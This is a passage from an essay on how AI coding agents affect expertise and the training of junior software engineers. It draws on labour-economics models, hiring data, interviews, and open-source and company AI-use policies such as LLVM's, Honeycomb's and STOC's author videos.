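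Over a decade, a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation in an occupation's average expertise was associated with about 1.8% higher wages and about 5% lower employment, relative to other occupations. Independently of expertise, occupations that lost tasks overall tended to lose jobs. Changes in expertise explain only about 4% of the differences in wage growth that remain after accounting for the number of tasks and the broad type of job. The data end in 2018, before AI could write much code.

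### The same arithmetic on the payment team

Suppose an engineer on the payment team does four tasks. Restarting stalled charges needs skill level 1, adding tests needs level 2, writing code needs level 3, and deciding on a design and explaining it needs level 6. The average level is 3.

| What the agent takes over | Skill needed for what is left | Average | Hardest task left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 3 | 6 |
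| Restarting stalled charges | 2, 3, 6 | 3.67 | 6 |
| Deciding on and explaining the design | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |

The last column is there because Autor and Thompson use the average in their data but the hardest task in their theory, which assumes that people can enter an occupation only if they can do every task that machines can't. By that standard, automating the restarts doesn't change who can do the job, while automating the design opens it to anyone with a skill of 3.

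Now suppose the team's manager considers explaining a design to be toil, just typing up a decision that is already obvious, and scores that task 1 instead of 6. The manager's scores for the four tasks are then 1, 2, 3 and 1, which average 1.75. After the agent takes over the explanations, the remaining three tasks average 2, so the manager reports that automation has made the job more skilled. An engineer who scored explaining a design at 6 looks at the same three tasks and reports that the average has fallen from 3 to 2.

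The manager could reply that deciding and writing up are separate tasks, and that the agent does only the second. If the decision scores 6 and the write-up 1, the job has five tasks with an average score of 2.6, which rises to 3 when the write-up is automated. This works if the two tasks can be separated. Autor and Thompson give travel expenses as an example of an easy task that can't be separated from the rest of a job. Professionals file their own because only the traveller knows why the money was spent. A change description has the same problem, and if writing it also exposes gaps in the reasoning, automating it removes part of the decision work.

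Autor and Thompson also assume that once a machine can do a task, nobody needs the skill for it. That is reasonable for adding up columns of figures. But if engineers still have to judge whether an agent's retry design is safe, they need most of the skill it takes to design it themselves.

A high average can also hide a problem. If the agent takes over the restarts, the tests and the code, only the design is left and the average is 6. The job looks excellent by that measure, but no beginner could start in it. Autor and Thompson treat the supply of expertise as fixed, as economists often do, so their model has no beginners who become experts.

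### How beginners pay for their training

New recruits cost more than their pay, because experienced colleagues spend time answering their questions and correcting their work. Firms accept this cost partly because recruits do useful routine work while they learn. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes traditional apprenticeship as this kind of exchange, in which apprentices pay for their training by accepting less than the market wage. This gives an economic reason for RAND's worry that automating drudgery would cut off the supply of experts.

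In an invented example, an agent can do the routine work of a software firm's recruit in their first two years for $10,000 a year. Once the firm has the agent, that work is worth only $10,000 a year.

| Over two years | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit's pay | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Seniors' time | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Value of the recruit's routine work | $220,000 | $20,000 |
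| Firm's loss | $40,000 | $240,000 |

Suppose a trained engineer is then worth $40,000 a year more to the firm than they cost. Before agents, the firm got its money back after one more year, but with agents it takes six. The recruit could offer to work for less, but they would have to work for nothing to bring the firm's loss back down to $40,000.

The recruit may also leave. If a rival offers the newly trained engineer $20,000 a year more, the rival still gains $20,000 a year and has spent nothing on training. Every firm would therefore prefer to hire seniors whom somebody else has trained, and if they all wait, there will eventually be none to hire. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) raises the same possibility, that firms will hire fewer juniors and hope to find senior judgment elsewhere. Poaching is less attractive, though, because part of what a recruit learns on the payment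 team is the theory of that particular program, which is worth little to a rival.

### Who learns from whom

Beginners might learn less even if firms kept hiring as many of them. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models people who live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Experts differ in skill, and much of what they know is tacit, meaning nobody can fully write it down. A novice learns it by working beside an expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. Machines can do some of the routine work, and novices do the rest.

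In this model, novices want to work for the best experts and will accept low wages to do so, but wages can't go below zero. They also can't borrow to pay for a place, because a lender can't repossess knowledge. They can therefore offer a sought-after expert only their labour, which automation makes less valuable.

Suppose the best engineer in a city needs four novices, and an agent cuts that to two. The other two find work with a less able engineer, so nobody is unemployed. Output rises at once because the machines are more productive and the less able engineer can now find staff. But the next generation has two people as good as the best engineer instead of four, so fewer people can pass on that level of skill. Ide shows that growth can slow for this reason, and that the losses to later generations can outweigh the immediate gain.

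The effect reverses if agents let the best engineer run enough additional projects. With twice as many projects and two novices on each, four people learn from the best engineer, the same number as before. With three times as many projects, six do. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI fits the earlier case better, perhaps because an expert's attention limits how many projects they can supervise. This reading is tentative because nobody has yet tracked which mentors displaced juniors end up with.

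The main version of Ide's model optimistically assumes that any routine task gives a novice full access to the expert's knowledge, so novices automatically match their mentor. Under this assumption, restarting stalled charges teaches as much as debugging beside a senior engineer. In an extension, Ide lets some routine tasks teach nothing, which is closer to real software work by Osmani's account of which work counts as practice. The closest related model, by Garicano and Rayo, is about whether AI leaves an arrangement between a single expert and novice worth entering, whereas Ide's covers a whole economy.

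### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on hiring comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses monthly records on between 3.5 and 5 million employees from ADP, an American payroll company. The paper ranks occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do and compares employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with employment in June 2026.

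Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest, compared with a 15% gap a year earlier. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

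Young people's employment has fallen mostly because firms have hired fewer of them, rather than dismissed more. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, and there is no such decline where people mainly use it to help with their own work. Pay has hardly moved in either group, so the change in wages that Autor and Thompson's theory predicts hasn't shown up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that opposing effects may be cancelling out, or that wages are slow to adjust.

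They say plainly that these figures don't prove AI is the cause, and three of their own checks explain why:

- When they allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths roughly halves, from 18% to 9%. Education could be a rival explanation. It could also be how AI has its effect, if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.
- Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and were already falling back before ChatGPT. But they were back at their 2018–2019 level by late 2022, and the decline among young workers continued for more than three years after that.
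- National survey data show a much smaller gap. From 2022 to 2024 it was about 2 percentage points, which could be chance, compared with 13 in the payroll records.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) said the diagnosis in an earlier version of the study was flawed. One rival explanation is the rise in interest rates in 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with a measure of each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and their estimate barely changed. Leaving out computer occupations also made almost no difference, so the pattern isn't just a slump in technology hiring.

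Evidence from other countries is mixed. In *Generative AI* (2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. This resembles the American pattern. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

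*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) summarises several other studies that found little or no effect on juniors in particular. In Germany, the link between AI exposure and young people's employment was not statistically significant after researchers allowed for remote work and the recession. Across 110 economies, online job adverts fell more in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones.

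Rost and Stephany also ran an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms. They asked each manager to imagine needing extra capacity for a long time. Some managers read that the work was standardised and clearly structured, and others that it needed judgment and independent problem-solving. Those told that the work needed judgment were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale, and attached slightly more importance to human oversight. Before the experiment, managers on average had said they expected AI to reduce their hiring of beginners over the next two years and, to a lesser extent, of experienced people. The study measured intentions rather than actual hiring, but it suggests that beginners are safest in jobs made up of the harder tasks, which they are least able to do.

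Something like this may already be happening in software. Rost and Stephany cite a study by Westby and colleagues in which junior software vacancies fell compared with senior ones after ChatGPT's release, and employers asked for more experience and problem-solving in the junior jobs that remained. Autor and Thompson's theory would predict this for a job that has lost its easy tasks.

### Fewer beginners, or beginners who learn less

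A shortage of senior engineers in ten years could come about because firms hire fewer juniors or because a smaller share of those juniors become seniors. Suppose firms in a country hire 100 juniors a year and half become seniors. If firms hire only 80 and teach them as well as before, the number who become seniors falls from 50 to 40. It also falls to 40 if firms still hire 100 but only 40% become seniors. A subsidy for hiring juniors would fix the first problem but do little for the second.

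Payroll records can show that firms hire fewer juniors, but not what those juniors know. The evidence on learning comes from experiments with coding assistants, which suggest that people learn less when AI does the task but can't show how many juniors firms will hire. Ide's model shows that juniors can learn less even when firms don't hire fewer of them.

The two problems appear together in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (Yu and Moon, 2026), which is based on interviews with 14 people in South Korea in March 2026. Six were software engineers with at least six years' experience. The other eight, called juniors in the paper, were students or recent graduates who had not yet started their careers, so their accounts are mostly about university.

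Most of the senior engineers said they now did work with AI that they would once have given to a junior. A startup founder had let many juniors go in the second half of 2025 and noticed no effect on productivity. "What can a junior engineer do better than a 100,000-won Claude subscription?" the founder asked, and could think of nothing. The founder had started out doing this sort of work as a part-time developer, writing code to order and debugging every day. The founder also said that who would become the next senior was a serious problem that nobody had solved.

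The founder's account illustrates the training problem. The founder saved money straight away, but years later the firms that need senior developers will struggle to find them. One startup that kept its junior developers would not solve that shortage and might well lose them to a competitor, so it would be unfair to call the decision short-sighted.

A senior engineer at a large company disagreed, saying that juniors there did much the same work and learned much the same things as before, only with AI available. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes at big companies may keep the cost of beginners' work from being compared with the price of an AI subscription. This is a guess from one interview, but it is financially plausible, since a firm that expects to keep its engineers for decades can wait six years to get its money back.

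The students described learning less. One had taken two related courses, one before using AI heavily and one after, and got the same grade in both, but felt real growth in the first and mostly got better at using GPT in the second. The student had tried to do assignments alone, but stopped when classmates who used AI were getting nearly perfect scores, because the disadvantage had become too great. So the students face a version of the firms' problem, because learning the slow way is only worthwhile if others do it too.

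Yu and Moon recruited people through their own contacts, so they can't say how common any of this is. The students' accounts are also untested self-reports. The interviews are most useful for showing how people come to act against what they think is needed.

### Can AI teach the beginners instead?

Optimists reply that AI also makes beginners better. A recruit can ask an agent why the payment service stores keys without waiting for a senior engineer to be free, and can attempt a change in the first month that would once have had to wait a year. One senior engineer in Yu and Moon's study thought juniors could easily use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge of a field, and another expected children who grow up building things with AI to start work at a senior level.

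There is good evidence that beginners produce more with AI. Rost and Stephany cite research on knowledge work that found some of the largest productivity gains among less experienced workers. The evidence that beginners keep the benefit is weaker. Contractor and Reyes's students learned more with AI when they were trying to learn. But the inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists found more growths with AI and were no better without it afterwards, and the drafting assistant that improved senior patent lawyers' later unaided work did not improve junior lawyers'.

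If each junior gets more done, a firm may need fewer of them, as Rost and Stephany point out, but the extra output may also make a junior worth training again. In the invented firm, if an AI tutor cut the cost of seniors' time from $30,000 a year to $10,000, the firm would recover its money in five years instead of six. If instead a recruit working with an agent did harder work, worth $60,000 a year more than the agent could produce alone, it would take three years. With both changes, it would take two.

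So the tutoring helps the firm much less than the harder work does, at least with these numbers. The optimists' case depends mainly on how much a beginner can add to an agent's work in the first year or two. That amount will shrink as agents improve unless beginners improve faster. I know of no study that has measured it.

Employers could build the first job around correcting AI. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* sketches this for call centres. A recruit would start by handling calls, then take the difficult cases that AI passes on to people, check the quality of AI's answers, design its conversations, and finally supervise the operation. In software, a recruit might begin by reviewing an agent's small fixes, but checking also takes skill. A senior engineer told Yu and Moon that AI had made code easy to generate but that verifying it still took a lot of effort, and people learned to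 verify code largely by getting their own code wrong.

Another engineer in the study described a gentler start. Newcomers to that team first find something as small as a missing full stop in a live product, correct it, open a pull request, get it reviewed and follow it to release. Later tasks are larger and come without instructions, until the newcomers have to find a problem themselves. An agent could fix the full stop in seconds, but the team gives the task to newcomers to show them how a change reaches customers.

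## Where software teams can draw the line

The team that gives newcomers a missing full stop to fix treats the same job as toil for an experienced engineer and training for a recruit. Teams can sort other tasks in a similar way by asking four questions about each one:

- Does doing the task leave understanding in someone who will need it?
- Does the machine have access to the reasons?
- How costly is it if nobody understands the result?
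- Is the task practice for a skill that people still need?

The question about understanding comes from the argument that explaining a decision is part of making it, and the question about practice comes from Bainbridge. The other two come from the case for automation. Without the reasons for a change, a machine can't explain it as well as its author can, but that may not matter where mistakes do little harm.

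There is a lot of code that nobody will need to understand. In *Don't Outsource the Learning*, Osmani (2026) would automate boilerplate, code that only connects other code, and throwaway scripts. He still wants someone on the team to understand the architecture, because somebody has to respond when the program crashes or a security review finds a structural flaw.

Nobody has tested these questions as a set, and two engineers may answer them differently. But a team can check some of the answers more easily than it can check a general argument about what counts as toil. The team can look for a document that mentions the support staff's Mondays to find out whether an agent has access to the reasons for the payment change. A colleague can ask an author about a change that an agent described a month later to find out whether the author understands it.

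The table applies the questions to eight tasks on the payment team. A dependency is an outside library that the service relies on, boilerplate is standard code that looks much the same in every program, and a changelog is a list, written for users, of what is new in each release. An incident review is the team's written account of an outage and its causes.

| Task | Leaves needed understanding? | Agent has the reasons? | Cost if nobody understands | Practice for a needed skill? | Who does it |
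|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency update note | No | Yes, in the library's release notes | Low | No | Agent |
| Boilerplate code | Little | Yes | Low | Only for recruits | Agent, though recruits write some |
| Changelog | Little | Yes, if change descriptions give them | Low | No | Agent |
| Payment change's description | Yes | Some | High | Yes | Engineer |
| Design document | Yes | Some | High | Yes | Engineer, with an agent raising objections |
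| Alert triage | Yes | Mostly, in the logs | Usually low | Yes | **Answers conflict:** agent, plus regular practice |
| Incident review | Yes | Some | High | Yes | Engineers, with an agent compiling the timeline |
| Code review | Yes | Enough to find bugs | Depends on the code | Yes | **Answers conflict:** split by risk |

These answers are for ordinary cases. An update to the library that encrypts card numbers needs more thought than an update to one that formats dates. The changelog also depends on another row, because an agent writing it will have no reasons to pass on if engineers stop putting them in their change descriptions.

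The answers can conflict, as they do for alert triage, which means working out what an alert is about and how urgent it is. An agent can read the same logs as the engineer when a charge stalls, and a wrong diagnosis usually delays a customer by a few minutes, which favours handing the task over. But engineers learn how the service breaks by tracing charges through it, and diagnosis is the sort of reasoning that pilots struggled with when they lost their usual automation, so there are also reasons to keep it. The answers conflict because two of the questions are about the result and two are about the person doing the task.

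The team can therefore separate restarting charges from diagnosing why they stalled. The agent restarts every stalled charge straight away, so no customer waits. For one alert in four, the engineer on call also traces the charge and writes down a diagnosis before seeing the agent's. The team can then compare the two and find out how often the agent gets the cause wrong. At two alerts a week, the engineers make 26 diagnoses a year, or about four each for a team of six. It's unclear whether four a year is enough to keep the skill.

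In code review, an agent can find a bug without knowing why anyone wanted the change. Bakker (2026), in *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, suggests that authors check their code with agents before opening a pull request, then say in the description where they want a person's judgment, such as on the name of a new public interface. If they want none, they write one sentence on what changed and why, and a team with enough trust and automated checks merges the change without further review. This would save reviewers a lot of time. But authors can only ask about doubts they have, and the payment engineer began to doubt the overlapping retries only while writing the full explanation.

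### Rules in open-source projects

Open-source maintainers have had to write their rules down because they review changes from strangers, who can now produce them in minutes. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) analysed 281 AI policies from popular GitHub repositories and other well-known projects. Of these, 83.3% permit or encourage AI for code and 14.9% forbid it. About two-thirds require a lot of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing or being able to explain the change. The rules are new and still changing. Of the 92 separate policy files they tracked over time, 84 were created in 2026, and about half had already been revised.

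Projects are stricter about conversation than about code. Some policies (27.8%) ban AI from comments, discussions and reviews, others (13.9%) permit it, and most don't mention it. The Vector project, which makes a tool for moving logs between systems, encourages contributors to use AI but tells them to "Keep conversations human".

Many of these rules protect the reader's time, as Varda's ban and Willison's collapsed descriptions do. LLVM, a set of compiler tools used by several programming languages, lets contributors use any tool if a human is in the loop. Kleckner (2026), in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*, quotes the main rule, that contributors must read and review all AI-generated code or text before asking anyone else to review it. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* cites a rise in nuisance contributions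 during 2025 as the reason for the policy, and says a human author must attest that a change is worth the time it takes to review. webpack, a tool for packaging website code, calls unreviewed AI output an "extractive contribution" because it extracts design and review work from the maintainers.

Another LLVM rule protects learning by barring contributors from using AI to fix issues labelled "good first issue", which are rarely urgent and exist to help newcomers get to know the codebase. The rule covers experienced contributors too, because an expert with an agent could fix all of these issues in an afternoon and leave none for beginners. Hora and colleagues also found two policy changes elsewhere that barred AI from issues tagged as easy and supplied with instructions.

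The terminal program Ghostty has the rule closest to Naur's idea of a theory. Its guide says people should not contribute if they can't explain, without AI's help, what their changes do and how they interact with the rest of the system, though they may gain that understanding by questioning an agent. However, the maintainer says the rule is meant to save time, since he runs the project in his spare hours. Palisadoes, another open-source project, lets authors submit generated code they don't fully understand if they point out those parts to reviewers.

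Other rules keep people accountable for the code they submit. The social network Mastodon holds the human contributor solely responsible for a change. The maintainers of Requests, a Python library, require contributors to remove any label that credits an AI as co-author and to take responsibility for every line.

A few projects accept changes that their contributors don't fully understand. Gemini Voyager says contributors need not fully understand every line an agent writes, and Plate welcomes such changes and asks for the prompts if possible.

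In the forum thread *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, contributors to the programming language Mojo argued about what such understanding is worth. One of them had asked an agent for a function that capitalises text. The function handled only the basic English alphabet and was rejected. He hadn't known about the earlier discussions of this problem, and argued that writing the function by hand would have taken an hour instead of five minutes and still ended in rejection. Another contributor replied that anyone writing it by hand would have looked first at Mojo's existing functions for upper and lower case, and discovered how complicated the rules are for other scripts.

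Judged by the understanding question, the hour is worth spending only if the first contributor, or someone he talks to, will work on Mojo's text functions again. He proposed having an agent search past discussions before anyone writes code. That would give the agent more of the reasons but wouldn't necessarily teach the contributor anything.

### Honeycomb's norms

Honeycomb sells tools for understanding how running software behaves. It published its AI norms in August and September 2026, a year after its founders asked every employee to try to double their productivity with AI.

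Majors (2026) describes the quarrel behind them in *Confessions of an Unrepentant Slop Snob*. Half the company was furious at getting twenty-page documents in place of five bullet points, replies that began "Claude says…", and documents to review that the sender hadn't read. The other half felt they were working faster, as the company had asked, while some colleagues hadn't updated their habits in years. They were sick of reviewing documents full of errors that a single pass would have caught.

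Majors, a co-founder, kept insisting that only the quality of the work mattered, yet she unsubscribed from any newsletter that sounded like AI. She resolved this contradiction by considering the purpose of a piece of writing. She distinguished functional writing, which is valuable for its ideas, from relational writing, which is valuable because a particular person thought it. AI mostly causes anger when it replaces relational writing.

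Honeycomb's *AI Norms & Values, Part 3 of 3* (2026) turns this into a scale that runs from personal opinions through professional opinions and prose documents to software. It puts architecture decisions among the prose documents, whose value doesn't depend on who wrote them, so by that scale an agent could reasonably write the payment team's design document. The table above gives that job to an engineer because of the understanding the author gains by writing the document, whereas Honeycomb's scale is based on what readers get from it.

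Honeycomb doesn't let managers generate a performance review with AI, skim it and pass it on, partly because writing helps people develop the judgment the company relies on.

Most of the other norms protect the reader's time. People should read every word of an AI-generated document before sending it. They should also "address the envelope" by saying what they are sending, why, and what they want back. Honeycomb considers it rude to spend five minutes generating code and expect a colleague to spend hours reviewing it, but fine to say that it took five minutes and ask for a five-minute opinion. People shouldn't use "Claude did it" as an excuse, and they should readily say how they made a document when asked.

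### A video of the author

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, checks authors' understanding more directly by requiring each paper submitted for its 2027 meeting to come with a video in which an author explains the work. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them, and the committee doesn't want speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results.

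STOC's *Author Video Instructions* asks for a 20- to 30-minute video presented by a listed author who is visible on screen. AI may help with the slides and editing but may not give the talk. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

STOC also now puts authors' names on submissions because people should stand behind their work, and it limits each person to five papers to protect reviewers' time. The last two conferences each drew about 800 submissions. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, and the STOC list shows 1,665. There might have been more without the limit.

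If the 99 committee members watched every video once, each member would spend roughly six to eight hours watching. An author could also learn a talk from a script that an AI wrote, and reviewers can't question a recording. A software team has an easier job because it can question the author directly. The committee calls its rules experiments, and there are no results yet because STOC won't notify authors until February 2027.

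### Tools and habits for learning

Agents could do some of the teaching that they displace. Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Teach*, a proposal from the consultancy Accenture's research labs, want developers to pick up knowledge during ordinary work, as they did when they had to search for answers. Their prototype, SHIELD, runs beside a coding agent in the developer's editor:

1. The coding agent records each change it makes, with its reasons, the alternatives it considered and how confident it is.
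2. SHIELD looks in this record for a concept that the developer may not know, and puts a question about it in a queue.
3. The developer answers in their own words, whenever they choose.
4. If the answer reveals a gap, SHIELD writes a short lesson and later checks whether the developer has understood it.

Their example resembles the payment team's problem. A developer asks an agent to fix the retries in a payment service, and the agent replaces the fixed waits between retries with waits that grow longer and vary at random. SHIELD asks the developer to explain the main idea, finds that they only partly understand it, and offers a lesson.

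Mehra and colleagues have not measured whether anyone learns from SHIELD, but they report promising feedback from demonstrations to colleagues and plan user studies. SHIELD first estimates what a developer knows from code they wrote themselves, and developers who use agents will have less and less of it. It also never interrupts, so a busy developer can ignore the queue. Sankaranarayanan's explanation gate, which had a measured benefit for beginners, didn't let people continue until they had answered.

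Osmani points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already offer learning modes. Anthropic's asks questions and stops so that the user can write some of the code. He believes almost nobody uses them for production work, and gives no measurements of their effect.

Osmani's own suggestions take only a few minutes each. Before asking for a fix, an engineer writes two or three sentences on what the problem might be. In unfamiliar territory, they ask for an explanation and the alternatives before asking for code. Occasionally they rebuild by hand something a model wrote. Osmani presents no test of these habits. The nearest evidence is that people who asked for explanations scored well in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, but they had chosen to work that way, so the explanations may not have caused the higher scores. A monthly drill with a broken charge resembles the advice that pilots should sometimes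 fly by hand, but it is also untested as a way to preserve engineers' skills.

### What it costs to keep people involved

Rules that require a person's attention take up more time as agents produce more changes. Suppose a handwritten change description takes ten minutes. At thirty changes a month, the payment team would spend five hours a month writing them. Majors's *AI Norms & Values, Part 1 of 3* lists a recent Honeycomb article about handling 30 to 70 pull requests a day. At that rate, the same rule would take 5 to 12 hours a day. A team that busy has time to handwrite descriptions only for the changes that need them.

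People also don't reliably follow the rules. Li, Chase and colleagues (*Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, 2026) looked at eight scientific Python projects whose pull request forms all ask contributors to disclose AI use. In the median project, only 4.56% of pull requests from January to September 2026 included a disclosure. Agents drafted more than 40% of pull requests across GitHub that September, so many contributors to these projects probably don't disclose their AI use. However, the projects may attract less AI-written code than most.

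Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as AI slop, or low-quality generated work. Contributors had disclosed AI use in 14% of them. The sample is skewed because maintainers flagged some changes only for looking AI-generated, and two projects account for about 42% of the pull requests.

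*Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study that linked explicit AI policies with more disclosure of AI use, but projects that write policies may attract more careful contributors anyway. Contributors may also hide their AI use if they expect reviewers to distrust AI-written code. The Deno project, which makes a tool for running JavaScript, promises not to penalize contributors for using AI but rejects pull requests it suspects of hiding it. Rules that require contributors to understand their code are harder to enforce than disclosure rules, because a contributor can pass a reviewer's question to an agent and paste in the answer. Stricter measures may drive away good contributors along with bad ones. Hora and colleagues think it is unclear whether banning users or restricting newcomers is sustainable.

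Companies also have to keep up with competitors. Majors and Nakashima (2026) write in *AI Norms & Values, Part 2 of 3* that Honeycomb aims to be among the 10% most AI-enabled and productive engineering teams at companies of its size and stage. By the end of the year, it wants to merge at least a quarter of its pull requests without human review while keeping the share of changes that cause failures under 3%. It also wants to keep incident response sustainable, and admits that this already needs correcting.

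Osmani would rather ship 80% of what he could and learn everything he needs to, but he says managers and customers will only ever ask about what he ships. An engineer whose colleagues ship as much as they can may find that choice hard to defend, as the Korean student did when classmates using AI got nearly perfect scores. LLVM can reserve its easy issues for learners because those issues are seldom urgent. A company with customers waiting would have to give its recruits time that a competitor might spend on new features.
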